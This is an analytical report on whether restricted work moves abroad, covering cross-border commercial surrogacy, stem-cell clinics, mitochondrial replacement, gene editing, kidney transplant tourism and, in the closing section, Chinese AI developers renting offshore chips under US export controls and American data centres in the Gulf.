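It's unclear how large the Cambodian market became. BioEdge's *Surrogacy business shifts to Cambodia* cites a Sydney Morning Herald report that at least 14 clinics had opened in Phnom Penh since Thailand changed its policy. Most appeared to be Thai and some were Indian, and most of the surrogates were Thai. But Rita Bakshi, who chaired a fertility centre in Delhi, told The Hindu in 2016 that Cambodia had only "one or two players". A pro-surrogacy campaign group also said the country had only a few clinics, with part-time doctors. The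 higher count may include agencies that found clients and surrogates but used someone else's laboratory. Bakshi was recommending Ukraine instead, so she may have understated the number of clinics in Cambodia.

Chea and Cox (2015) reported in *Gov't to Crack Down on Surrogacy Clinics* that Cambodian officials planned to treat surrogacy as human trafficking. The health ministry banned it in October 2016. No single scandal seems to have prompted the government to act. Officials had watched the business arrive from Thailand, and a village chief in Takeo province had complained to the police about recruiters. He told Wilson, in *How Asia's surrogate mothers became a cross-border business*, that at least a dozen women in his village had given birth for foreigners.

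The ban came while many surrogates were pregnant. The authorities stopped recognising the babies' birth certificates, and foreign couples couldn't take the babies home. In April 2017 the government agreed to let couples leave with children conceived before the ban, if they could prove the date of conception.

In 2017, a Cambodian court sentenced Tammy Davis-Charles, an Australian nurse who had moved her surrogacy business from Thailand to Cambodia, to 18 months in prison for acting as an intermediary and falsifying documents. Two of her Cambodian staff received the same sentence. The case involved more than 23 Cambodian women. TRT World's *Cambodia jails Australian nurse over illegal surrogacy clinic* reports that her clients paid $50,000 to $70,000 and the surrogates received $10,000 to $12,000.

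Governments closed their markets faster each time. India barred foreigners thirteen years after legalising commercial surrogacy. Thailand had been a popular destination only since 2011, according to *International Surrogacy as Disruptive Industry in Southeast Asia*, and Cambodia acted about two years after its first surrogacy clinic opened. Agencies also moved faster, because they had less to build each time. A Thai agency could bring its own doctors, clients and surrogates to Phnom Penh, and needed little from Cambodia except the absence of a surrogacy law.

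### Splitting a pregnancy between countries

The business next spread to Laos, which had no law on surrogacy, and to Myanmar. Thai police caught a man taking six large refrigerated containers of sperm into Laos. Some of the Lao clinics employed Thai doctors who had worked in the trade at home. Because Lao hospitals were poor, some surrogacy agencies transferred embryos in Laos and sent the surrogates to Thailand for pregnancy care. Cambodian surrogates also gave birth in Bangkok hospitals, where law enforcement couldn't tell them from other pregnant women.

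Part of the commercial surrogacy trade therefore continued in Thailand after the country banned it. Elina Nilsson studied Thai surrogates for her doctorate after the ban. She found that they travelled to China, Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam to have embryos implanted and to give birth, according to Uppsala University's *The vulnerability of surrogate mothers in a global market* (2022).

The trade was still going in 2026. Jones describes a Thai woman, Nicha, who was looking after the third baby she had carried for pay until the child's father took it to China. Surrogates in the region can earn up to $15,000. Many recent cases involve Chinese clients or organisers, although China prohibits surrogacy too. Before the bans, reporters had mostly written about Westerners, Israelis and Indians.

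Police and courts have become more active. In July 2025 police broke up a surrogacy ring and found 11 babies, and in March 2026 a court in Ninh Binh, Vietnam, sentenced ten women for their part in it. According to VietNamNet's *10 nữ bị cáo trong đường dây mang thai hộ*, a Chinese man set up the ring, which implanted embryos in China, housed the pregnant women in Cambodia and brought them back to Vietnam to give birth. Each surrogate received 300 million dong, about $11,000. In July 2026 a Bangkok court jailed doctors and brokers for running a commercial surrogacy ring (Tomas, 2026, *Thailand Jails Doctors And Brokers Over Transnational Surrogacy Operation*).

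Two of the ten had their sentences suspended, and the longest was three years. They were charged with organising surrogacy, but at least one had been a surrogate herself, and many of the ring's surrogates had stayed on as brokers or nannies. This makes it hard to separate the people who run the trade from the women it uses. Surrogates can also face arrest or deportation for carrying a child. An investigation of the New Life clinic chain, published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, found that a Cambodian garment worker's surrogacy had led to her arrest for attempted child trafficking. After a raid in Phnom Penh on 24 October 2026, the authorities prepared to deport four pregnant Vietnamese women, according to Kiripost's *Four Pregnant Vietnamese Women Caught in Suspected Illegal Surrogacy* (2026).

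### Ukraine, Georgia and Latin America

Most Western clients went to countries where surrogacy was legal or unregulated, rather than following the trade underground. These included Mexico, until it restricted foreigners in 2016, and then Ukraine, Russia and Georgia.

Australia has the most useful figures on where intended parents went, because children born abroad have to apply for citizenship. *A record number of Australian children born overseas through surrogacy*, by Page Provan, a law firm that handles surrogacy cases, gives the government's count of births for years ending in June.

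| Country of birth | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68 | 121 | 137 |
| Georgia | 33 | 76 | 48 |
| Colombia | 12 | 32 | 38 |
| Mexico | 14 | 18 | 35 |
| Argentina | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| Ukraine | 43 | 21 | 23 |
| Canada | 22 | 37 | 22 |
| Thailand | 6 | 11 | 5 |

India, Nepal and Cambodia are not among the top eleven countries for 2025. The number for Georgia fell by more than a third that year, and Page Provan thinks the likely reason was a government plan to exclude foreigners, which Georgia had already dropped. If so, the threat of a ban was enough to send clients elsewhere. Australians also turned away from Greece after police arrested staff at a clinic in Crete in 2023. Kyrgyzstan and Uganda first appeared in the figures in 2025, with fewer than five births each.

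Bans explain only some of these moves. Clients moved from Ukraine to Georgia because of Russia's invasion, and a shortage of surrogates probably reduced the number who went to Canada.

Georgia's own figures show how fast a new surrogacy destination can grow. Zaza Lominadze, chair of the parliament's health committee, said that fewer than 400 surrogate children crossed the border in 2019 and nearly 3,000 in 2026. He counted 26 facilities and about 13,100 births since 2012, according to apsny.ge's *С 2012 года в Грузии методом суррогации родилось около 13 100 детей*. Avvenire's *La Georgia prova a bandire la maternità surrogata (che sta dilagando)* (2026) gives just under 4,700 births for 2017 to 2024 and says 98% of the clients are foreign couples. The two totals are hard to reconcile, since they would leave about 8,400 births for 2012 to 2016 and 2025 to 2026 combined.

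Georgia may be the next market to close. In November 2026 the ruling party announced a complete ban, for Georgians as well as foreigners. The Messenger's *Kobakhidze Explains Decision to Ban Commercial Surrogacy in Georgia* (2026) reports that the prime minister admitted the trade helped the economy but said no regulation could remove the exploitation. Eighteen surrogate children were in state care after clients refused them, and a judicial inquiry in 2025 had found that dozens of surrogates had suffered abuse or exploitation. Kommersant (2026) reported on 23 November that the party planned to pass the bills that week. By early December, there were no known reports that the bills had passed.

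### Dickenson's forecast

In February 2016 the bioethicist Donna Dickenson wrote for Project Syndicate that the global surrogacy trade was "slowly being shut down". She pointed out that the countries acting against it were the ones where it was most common, and she thought this refuted the idea that governments can't resist a market. She expected Cambodia and Malaysia to act next.

She was right about Cambodia, and the four Asian governments have not reversed their bans. Smartraveller, the Australian government's travel advice site, now lists Russia and Greece alongside them as former destinations where commercial surrogacy is illegal, at least for foreigners. But the global trade continued. Georgia alone had several times as many surrogate births in 2026 as in 2019, and Australians had more children through surrogacy abroad in 2025 than in 2020.

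Dickenson based her forecast on a sensible argument, recorded by Sexuality Policy Watch, that very poor countries did not have enough modern clinics to take all the parents whom India and Thailand had turned away. The Lao agencies that sent women to Thai hospitals faced this shortage. But she seems to have underestimated how much a foreign clinic could bring with it, and how many better-equipped countries would accept the business. Ukraine, Georgia, Colombia and Mexico all had fertility clinics already.

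### Whether the bans protected surrogates

Supporters of a ban have good evidence that the legal trade treated women badly. *Ethics and regulation of inter-country medically assisted reproduction* describes Indian surrogates who had to live in hostels throughout the pregnancy, where their diet was controlled and they had few family visits. Clients and doctors decided how many embryos to implant and whether to end a pregnancy. Some women had abortions without their consent, and caesareans were routine. According to The Conversation, clinics delivered babies early to fit the clients' time off work.

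In 2025, Reem Alsalem, the UN special rapporteur on violence against women and girls, called on all countries to work towards abolishing surrogacy on the grounds that it is exploitative. BMJ Group's *UN calls for ban on all forms of surrogacy* says she wants penalties for clients and agencies. Cambodia and Vietnam, by contrast, have also arrested surrogates.

Her critics told IPS (2025) that blanket bans could harm the women they are meant to protect. The researcher in The Conversation had made the same case. An agency that takes a woman to a country whose language she doesn't know also controls her housing, food and money. She can't easily go home or end the contract, and if the arrangement is illegal, she can't complain to the police about unpaid wages or bad medical care. The researcher wanted India and Thailand to legalise paid surrogacy, regulate it heavily, and give women the right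 to refuse a caesarean and to keep in touch with the child.

Some surrogates opposed the bans too. When India proposed its law, women at a large clinic in Gujarat protested with its director, Nayna Patel, who had a financial interest. Patel said only 25 of every 1,000 surrogates she handled were close relatives of the client. A former surrogate in Mumbai told Hibino that poor women couldn't earn as much in ordinary work and that bribes would keep the business going anyway.

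The critics are probably right that a surrogate is in more danger under a ban than in a legal market. But this comparison leaves out the women who never became surrogates because the clinics had closed. If a ban makes surrogacy twice as dangerous but cuts the number of surrogates by 90%, it prevents most of the harm in that country. Nobody knows how far the number fell in India or Thailand. Recent evidence on harm abroad is also scarce. Page (2026), a surrogacy lawyer who opposes Australia's restrictions, told the country's law reform commission that the latest data on possible exploitation by Australian clients dated from 2014.

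Heavy regulation might have worked better than either a free market or a ban, but none of the four countries tried it for paid surrogacy. India allowed the trade under guidelines for more than a decade but never passed a law requiring clinics to treat women decently.

### Fewer births, or births somewhere else

The open trade with foreigners ended in each country that closed its market. Thailand once received thousands of couples, but the Australian figures now list five births there, and organisers in Thailand risk prison. The remaining trade is hidden and probably smaller, though nobody has measured it.

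No one counted surrogate births worldwide before the bans, and no one has since. The Australian series comes closest to showing the trend. BioEdge reports 275 births abroad in the year to June 2020, a record at the time, and Page Provan gives 376 for 2024 and 377 for 2025. Births rose even though three Australian jurisdictions make it a crime for residents to hire a surrogate abroad. But these figures may miss many children. Page Provan's *Shocking Surrogacy Numbers* cites other official counts about twice as high, 761 for 2024 and 733 for 2025. The series also doesn't show what happened when India and Thailand closed. While India was still open, the founder of Surrogacy Australia guessed that about 500 Australian couples a year went abroad for surrogacy, according to BioEdge's *More Australians making use of international surrogacy services*. If he was right, the number may have dropped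 after the closures and then recovered.

The closures therefore seem to have moved surrogacy more than they reduced it. They probably did keep the trade smaller than it would otherwise have been, because they removed the cheapest destinations. Australians who go to the United States now pay A$300,000 or more. Some couples who could have afforded a clinic in India but not one in the United States may have given up, and they would not appear in any figures.

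## How often banned work moved and what stopped it

Surrogacy agencies moved from country to country as governments closed their markets. Banned work didn't spread like that in the other five cases, and in two there is no good evidence that it moved abroad at all.

| Case | Restriction | What moved | Rough scale | Time until the destination acted | What ended or reduced the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
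| Reproductive cloning | Criminal bans in more than 50 countries by 2007, no law in most others | A few would-be cloners, by their own account | No confirmed birth | No known action | Low success rates, few customers, stigma |
| Unapproved stem-cell treatments | Approval rules, which the United States seldom enforced | Patients and a few clinics, though most American sellers stayed at home | 2,754 American clinics in 2021, six businesses in Panama in 2025 | Costa Rica ordered a clinic to stop in 2010; Panama's 2018 decree has not stopped the trade | Letters and advertising bans in Canada and Australia |
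| Mitochondrial replacement | An American spending clause that blocks approval | One frozen embryo, then doctors and patients | One birth through Mexico, six or seven in Greece, an unknown number through Ukraine and Albania | No known closure in the ten years since the first birth | An FDA letter ended the New York part; clinics abroad still advertise |
| Germline editing | Chinese ministry rules without criminal penalties; the same American spending clause | Nothing in the Chinese case; at least one American start-up has looked for a host country | Three children | No destination involved; China halted the work within days and sentenced the scientist after 13 months | Prosecution in China, official opposition in Russia, lack of money at one American start-up |
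| Pathogen research | American funding pause from 2014 to 2017, broader funding limits since 2025 | No confirmed move | Eleven projects left without federal money for the disputed work | No destination involved | The pause itself, until case-by-case review let leading laboratories resume at home |
| Commercial surrogacy | Bans on payment or on particular clients | Clients, embryos, doctors, surrogates and agencies | Nearly 3,000 births in Georgia alone in 2026 | Thirteen years in India, about four in Thailand, about two in Cambodia | Bans ended the open trade in one country at a time, and it reopened elsewhere |

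In three of the cases (stem-cell treatments, mitochondrial replacement and surrogacy), people certainly went abroad to do or get something that the law at home blocked. The would-be cloners said they had done so too. But we can't infer from these cases what fraction of all bans people get around by going abroad.

### Why the table gives no rate

To work out how often banned work moved abroad, we would need to know how many times a country has restricted a risky procedure or experiment, including the times when nothing happened afterwards. Nobody has that number, because journalists don't write about a doctor who reads a new rule and drops her plans. They do write about one who goes to another country and delivers the first baby born through a new procedure.

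Counting only the known cases can greatly overstate how often banned procedures move abroad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries ban 100 procedures, of which ten move abroad and 90 stop. If the public learns of nine that moved but only two that stopped, 82% of the known cases (nine of 11) will have moved, compared with 10% of all cases.

Secrecy causes the opposite error. The surrogacy ring that sent Vietnamese women to China and Cambodia became known because police broke it up, and they may have missed others. A failed cloning attempt would be even easier to hide. Quiet compliance is probably much more common than secret travel, but this is a guess.

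The six cases were not chosen at random, either. Writers on the subject keep returning to them because they were controversial, and the controversy often began when somebody did the work or announced a plan to do it. AI Impacts studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials because it was looking for technologies that people had held back from, so those cases have the opposite bias. Adding them to the six would still not give a rate, because all nine were hand-picked.

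It isn't obvious what to count. Surrogacy could be one case that moved, four national bans that each displaced a trade, or many thousands of couples. Some of those couples gave up when India closed to them, which counts as a success for the ban if we count couples, but counting countries leaves them out.

The 2014 funding pause comes closest to a proper sample, because NIH listed the projects before anyone knew whether the scientists would go abroad. But as far as is known, nobody has traced what happened to the eleven projects that stayed paused.

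Hand-picked cases still show that banned work can move, and how it did. They can also show change over time. If the number of travellers falls by three quarters after a new law, the fall is real no matter how we found the example. But we can't use them to estimate how often such falls happen.

### Failure and weak demand

Technical failure probably did more than any government to prevent cloned babies. By Zavos's own account, all his transfers failed.

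But failure alone doesn't stop clinics from selling a procedure. The number of American clinics offering stem-cell injections grew even though most of the injections have no proven benefit. Clinics in four countries now advertise mitochondrial replacement for older women's eggs, although the Ukrainian clinic's own doctors found that it did not help women aged 37 and over.

The important factor seems to be whether customers can tell if the procedure worked. Someone who pays for a clone can tell, because they either get a baby with matching DNA or don't. But a man with arthritic knees may feel better for a few months after almost any injection, and a woman who has a baby after mitochondrial replacement can't know whether another round of ordinary IVF would have worked.

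Weak demand helps explain why nobody built a cloning business, and it may have slowed embryo editing too. Very few couples need editing to have a healthy child, and Bootstrap Bio ran out of money before it started any trials.

A government cannot rely on either cause, because both can disappear. Laboratories have cloned human embryos since 2013, and gene editing is more precise than it was in 2018.

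### Laws in the destination country

In India, Thailand and Nepal, a scandal or disaster helped to close the surrogacy market to foreigners.

Destination countries have done much less about stem cells and mitochondrial replacement. One likely reason is that the harm mostly appears in other countries. A surrogate usually lives in the destination country, and the baby stays there if the clients refuse to collect it, so local hospitals, police and newspapers have to deal with the result. A stem-cell patient may fly home before an infection sets in. Panama has no complaints on record after more than a decade of treating foreigners. If a child conceived in Albania develops a disease at age six in Florida, the Albanian authorities may never hear of it.

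The kidney trade fits this explanation. In the Philippines, poor people sold kidneys to foreigners and lived with the consequences at home. *Impact of legal measures prevent transplant tourism* (Padilla, Danovitch and Lavee, 2013) reports that the number of foreign transplant recipients there fell from 531 in 2007 to two in 2011, after the country tightened its law.

The stem-cell exception, Germany's XCell-Center, also fits the pattern. It closed after a young child died following an injection there, so the German authorities could see the harm.

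### Professional exclusion

The threat of losing professional standing also deters scientists, especially those who need something the profession controls, such as a university post, publication in a journal or a grant. The bird-flu moratorium of 2012 covered researchers on three continents, which no national law could have done.

The same pressure may explain why nobody with the skill to clone human embryos is known to have tried to start a pregnancy with one. Many scientists opposed Denis Rebrikov's plan to edit embryos in Moscow, but he said he was waiting for official approval, so the Russian health ministry probably did more to stop him than they did.

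He Jiankui started a pregnancy with edited embryos even though he risked losing his laboratory and university post. Private objections from colleagues who learned of the pregnancy didn't stop him. The profession and the courts punished him later. No one else is known to have started such a pregnancy since then, though it isn't clear whether other scientists fear the same punishment or don't have a method they trust.

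Professional exclusion has little effect on clinics that sell stem cells or surrogacy. A doctor who owns his clinic and finds patients through a website doesn't need a journal to accept his work. John Zhang kept his New York fertility clinic after the birth in Mexico, and only the FDA interfered with his plans.

### Pressure from the origin country

The FDA's 2017 letter to Zhang seems to have stopped his embryo work in New York, but not the work at the Kyiv clinic that worked with his company.

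Travel for kidney transplants is a better example, though it isn't one of the six cases. Unlike them, it has a yearly count of how many people from one country went abroad before and after that country acted. Patients with kidney failure also want a transplant very badly, so weak demand can't explain a fall in travel.

Israel had a severe shortage of organs. *Emergence of an Israel faith-based community organization facilitating live donor kidney transplantation* reports that hospitals there performed fewer than 150 kidney transplants a year in the early 2000s, too few for the waiting list. Many patients went abroad, and some of them bought a kidney. *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law* reports that the authorities tolerated this and even let the health funds that insure Israelis reimburse the cost.

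In 2008 Israel outlawed the organ trade and barred insurers from paying for transplants abroad unless they comply with both the host country's law and Israel's. *The Science and Social Necessity of Deceased Organ Donation* reports that an insurance company then refused to cover a transplant in Kosovo, and that an Israeli court dismissed the case against it.

The number of Israelis who had a kidney transplant abroad fell quickly, from a median of 143 a year in the three years up to 2008 to fewer than 45 a year in the three years after, according to *Effect of a legal initiative on deceased- and living-donor kidney transplantation* (Ashkenazi, Rahamimov and colleagues, 2013). Padilla and colleagues report a high of 155 in 2006 and a low of 35 in 2011, a fall of 77%.

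The fall in transplants abroad also lasted. Tablet reports that the number in 2013 was still only a quarter of its peak, and that most were lawful because many countries set aside some organs for foreign patients. *Ten years of Israel's organ transplant law* describes a marked decrease over the whole decade. Some patients may still pay cash and say nothing, but a kidney recipient needs drugs and check-ups for life, so the operation is hard to hide from doctors at home.

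The insurance rule may not have caused all of this. The Philippines shut out foreigners in the same years. If some Israelis had been going there, travel would have fallen somewhat even if insurers had kept paying, although insured patients could have tried another country. Padilla and colleagues call the two countries' experience a "natural experiment", but it can't separate the effects of the two laws because both countries changed their rules at about the same time.

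Israel also made it easier to get a kidney at home. *How did organ donation in Israel become a club membership model?* explains that parliament passed a law on brain death on the same day as the transplant law, to make up for the organs that patients would no longer buy abroad. The state began to reimburse living donors' expenses, and people who register as organ donors get priority if they need an organ.

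Ashkenazi and colleagues found that transplants from living donors in Israel rose from a median of 56 a year to 78, with a peak of 117 in 2011. That year, living-donor transplants in Israel were 61 above their old median and transplants abroad were 108 below theirs, so living donors at home made up for more than half of the fall in transplants abroad. Donations from deceased donors also rose that year.

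The timing suggests that the payments mattered independently of the rise in living donation. A median of 78 for the later years means that living donation was no higher than 78 in 2009 or 2010, before it jumped to 117. Travel had already fallen below 45 in at least one of those two years. The new donors are therefore probably a better explanation for why travel stayed low than for why it first fell.

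Padilla and colleagues also credit the Declaration of Istanbul, a statement against organ trafficking and transplant tourism that doctors and officials from many countries adopted at a meeting in spring 2008. The declaration is a professional norm that binds no government. It may have encouraged both countries to enforce their laws, but it doesn't explain well why Israel passed one. The parliament had debated the subject for years and, on one account, approved the law on 24 March, several weeks before the Istanbul meeting ended. Ashkenazi and colleagues date the law to May. The account that gives the March date stresses a different motive, Israel's wish to get off an international blacklist.

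Jacob Lavee, one of Padilla's co-authors, has publicly defended the Israeli system, so he isn't neutral about it. But the yearly counts don't depend on his opinion, and both studies found much the same fall.

Israel could act through a few insurers, which risked losing their licences and had little desire to pay for kidney transplants in Kosovo. Governments lack this option in most of the six cases. Most people who buy stem-cell injections or hire a surrogate abroad, for example, use their own money rather than insurance.

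### Surrogacy laws that apply abroad

Cohen wanted countries to punish their citizens much more often for what they do abroad. Surrogacy is a good test of whether that works, because parts of Australia have tried it for years and Italy began in 2024.

Paying a surrogate is a crime everywhere in Australia. New South Wales, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory, which together have about half the country's people, also make it a crime for their residents to pay one overseas. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Review of Surrogacy Laws* (2025) found that judges had occasionally referred parents for prosecution under these laws, but that no prosecution had followed. Queensland did prosecute some people under an older law, since repealed, that banned all surrogacy.

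Prosecutors have a good reason to hold back. By the time anyone can prove the offence, the couple are at home with a baby, and a prison sentence would separate the child from its parents. The judges who made the referrals had mostly learned of the cases because parents went to court about the child's legal status, so parents who expect trouble can avoid being discovered this way by not going to court.

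The evidence on deterrence is limited. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) concluded that the laws deterred some people and that others ignored or evaded them. Australians' surrogate births overseas rose 52%, from 246 in 2015 to 375 in 2024, according to the final report's figures as given in HeadTopics' *Australian Law Reform Commission Recommends National Surrogacy Framework*.

The laws may have had some effect even though the total rose, because demand was growing in other countries too. In Britain, applications to become the legal parent of a surrogate baby rose from 399 in 2016 to 758 in a recent year, according to The Week's *The growing debate over surrogacy laws in the UK*, which also cites a figure of more than 980 for 2025. A fair test would compare residents of Sydney and Brisbane, who in theory risk prosecution, with residents of Melbourne, who mostly don't, but the published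 totals don't allow that comparison.

The Australian Law Reform Commission's final report, *Enhancing Responsible Access* (2026), reached the federal parliament on 17 November. It recommends a national system in which parents must register before they make a surrogacy arrangement overseas. They would also have to get legal advice in both countries and take reasonable steps to avoid risky arrangements. According to Carolino's *Law Reform Commission suggests national approach to overseas surrogacy* (2026), the 47 recommendations include replacing what she calls "ineffective criminal prohibitions" with civil penalties. The government has said only that it will consider the proposals.

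The Australian Law Reform Commission thinks regulators would be more willing to impose fines than prosecutors have been to seek prison sentences, and that parents would have less reason to hide. Some people who wrote to the review instead asked for the existing offences to be enforced. Those offences have done little visible good, but nobody has enforced them, so the Australian record can't show whether enforcement would work.

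Italy, by contrast, has extended its surrogacy ban to citizens who go abroad. Under the 2004 law that made surrogacy a crime, prosecutors had to show that part of the offence took place in Italy. Law 169 of November 2024 removed that requirement for Italian citizens, who can now be prosecuted when they return home, as Fortune (2024) reported when the Senate passed the bill. The parliamentary briefing by Andreuccioli (2024), *Disposizioni in materia di maternità surrogata*, gives the penalties as three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. Even the smallest fine is several times what surrogacy costs in the United States.

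Italy claims the power to punish its own citizens for surrogacy abroad, but it claims no power over a Georgian clinic or its other clients. The law can at most remove Italians from the market, so the name Italian politicians give it, a "universal crime", is misleading.

Whether it has done so is unknown, because no figures have come to light on prosecutions under the new law or on how many Italians still travel. The law took effect in December 2024, and a couple who started looking for a surrogate the next month would probably not have had a baby before the end of 2025, so cases have had little time to reach court. ANSA's *Over 50 couples to appeal agst surrogacy universal crime* (2024) reports that within weeks of the vote, more than 50 couples were planning legal challenges, which suggests that the law had at least worried them.

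Italian courts still have to decide who a child's parents are. JURIST's *Italy dispatch* (2026) describes a ruling that recognised three legal parents for a child born through surrogacy abroad. A state can punish people for surrogacy and still recognise them as parents, but doing both is awkward, and the Australian experience suggests that prosecutors may not try for that reason.

The Israeli law affected people earlier in the process than these laws do. A kidney patient who learned that the insurer wouldn't pay might never leave home. An Italian or Australian couple can complete the arrangement and face the law only when they come back with a child, whom nobody wants to harm. This difference in timing may matter more than how severe the penalty is.

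### A legal route at home

People have less reason to travel if they can get what they want legally at home. Israel's living donors are the best evidence for this. Pathogen research provides some further evidence, since Kawaoka and Fouchier waited for case-by-case review instead of moving their laboratories.

A legal route helps only the people who qualify for it. Britain licenses mitochondrial replacement to prevent disease, and no British family with mitochondrial disease is known to have gone to Kyiv or Albania for it. Infertile couples are not eligible under the licence, and some have tried to get the treatment abroad.

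A legal route at home also has to be good enough to compete with going abroad. Australians may use a surrogate at home if she makes no profit. Such births in which the surrogate did not supply the egg rose from 27 in 2014 to 84 in 2023. Births overseas increased by more than twice as many over about the same period, and about 80% of Australian surrogacy arrangements still take place abroad. The ALRC attributes the shortage of surrogates partly to strict limits on what parents may reimburse, which can leave a surrogate out of pocket. It wants to allow fuller compensation, including a capped monthly payment, while keeping the ban on profit. Britain also limits surrogates to reasonable expenses, and most of the babies in its surrogacy applications were born abroad.

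Opening a legal route may not satisfy someone who wants the work itself to stop. For example, the looser rules in Florida and Montana will probably lead more people to have unproven treatments. Israel avoided this problem because it could separate the harm from the benefit. The objection was to buying kidneys from poor people, and patients can instead receive a kidney from a willing donor whose expenses the state covers. Nobody has found a comparable alternative to cloning a child.

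### Ending the work in one country or everywhere

Within Thailand, the ban on commercial surrogacy looks like a success because it ended the open trade. But agencies moved to Cambodia, so a couple in Sydney could still have a surrogate baby. Many disagreements about whether bans work come from looking at only one of these results.

Some figures don't show whether banned work stopped or moved. A destination country counts the foreigners who come, so its count falls when they go somewhere else. The Philippines' count of two foreign transplant recipients in 2011 shows that the country had closed, but not where the other 529 might have gone. An origin country's count of its own citizens, wherever they went, better shows whether the work has stopped. Israel's count fell by three quarters, but Australia's count of surrogate births rose while one Asian market after another closed.

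Even the figures for Israel's success count only Israeli patients. Patients from other countries could still buy the kidneys that Israelis no longer bought.

On present evidence, no one has made a cloned child, and no one has made a gene-edited child since He Jiankui's three. These are the only two of the six cases in which the work seems absent worldwide, and no treaty or worldwide ban explains either. Both need rare skills and have had few customers. Surrogacy needs only an ordinary fertility clinic and a woman willing to carry the child. Many countries have both, so plenty remained after four of them closed.

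### Before or after the first harm

Most of the interventions that left a clear public record came late. Germany's stem-cell centre closed after a child's death, and Thailand changed its surrogacy law after the Baby Gammy case. The FDA sued two stem-cell businesses in 2018, more than a year after Doris Tyler went blind. China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo when the three children born from edited embryos were already toddlers. Israel let its insurers pay for bought kidneys for years before it stopped the payments.

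Governments acted late partly because it took a victim to persuade them. Until someone suffers, it is easier to find the people who want a procedure than the people it might hurt. Cambodia is a partial exception because it banned surrogacy without waiting for a scandal of its own, but by then the trade had arrived from Thailand and many Cambodian women were already pregnant as surrogates.

A law passed after patients have started going abroad can still affect later patients before they leave. Once Israel had stopped the payments, the rule applied before each new trip. The extraterritorial surrogacy laws may also deter some couples before the trip, but the state can enforce them only after the surrogate has carried the child.

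Some causes acted before anyone was hurt, and it is harder to show what they prevented because there is no injury to point to. Technical failure kept cloned children from being born, but women still went through Zavos's embryo transfers. Approval rules prevented American trials of mitochondrial replacement, and some families went abroad. Russia's health ministry opposed Rebrikov's plan before he had transferred an embryo, and he is not known to have transferred one since.

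The bird-flu moratorium of 2012 is the clearest example of scientists stopping work they already knew how to do. Two groups had made altered bird-flu viruses, and nobody is known to have caught one. The halt lasted about a year. Only 39 people had to agree to it, and most of them needed the same journals and funders.

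## Whether frontier AI developers can move, and what has moved so far

Frontier AI developers are few, like the bird-flu researchers of 2012, and nearly all of them want the same advanced chips. But a developer's legal seat (where it is registered and run), training runs, staff and finished models can each move separately. A company can stay in Hangzhou and train its models in Malaysia, or register in Singapore while its founders are in Beijing.

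### Chinese training runs in south-east Asia

In November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest models in data centres across south-east Asia, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). They went abroad to use Nvidia's best chips, which American export controls kept out of China, rather than to escape a Chinese rule. The practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

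Some of the work stayed in China. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reportedly still trained its models at home, where it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the controls took effect. Chinese companies are also not allowed to send private data abroad, so they had to do any customising with a local client's data in China.

The offshore training appeared to be legal because the companies rented the chips. Since October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were for a company headquartered in China. Guidance from BIS (2026) explains that the requirement also covers companies with a Chinese parent, so Alibaba couldn't have a Singapore subsidiary buy the chips. But a Malaysian firm could import them, keep them in its own building and sell Alibaba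 time on them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly cover such rentals. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the seller ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The Biden administration tried to close this route in January 2025 with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced that May that it would drop the rule, and nobody enforced it. Rented chips then became a large part of China's supply. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's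 remote access to AI chips*.

The United States changed its position on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The National Law Review puts this low threshold at about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 334 of the newer B200s. BIS adds up the chips across linked data centres, so a developer can't easily avoid the requirement by splitting a training run among several small ones. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

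BIS also now maintains that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. If BIS is right, some of the rentals that a Singapore operator described in 2025 as "all legally compliant" were illegal from the start. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule, since BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access and the bill has not become law. Oddly, the new rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so under the rule a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Texas.

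Chinese companies reported trouble almost at once. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for his company's next models (CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). By early December, Z.ai was behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI had warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* adds that Tencent was considering moving up to half its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, which already couldn't meet demand. The rule was then two weeks old and nobody knew how strictly Washington would enforce it, so the delays may turn out smaller than the companies fear.

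Surrogacy agencies could respond to a ban by opening in another country. A Chinese developer can't easily avoid the licence requirement for Nvidia chips by moving abroad, because it applies wherever the chips go. Its main alternative is Chinese chips, which are scarcer and less capable.

### American data centres in the Gulf

Some American computing is due to move abroad too, with the government's encouragement. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), part of a project that Google's charity funds, lists what draws developers to the region: cheap energy, the two governments' sovereign wealth, and permissive rules on where companies can build. Training suits a distant site better than answering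 users' questions does, because no user is waiting for a reply during training.

Brookings doesn't rank these attractions. Only one involves the law, and it concerns building permits, not how a company must test or release a model. Power and money therefore explain the Gulf projects better than any wish to escape safety rules. Developers also aren't desperate for foreign power, since the United States connects new data centres to electricity faster than most countries do, although a connection can take years in some places.

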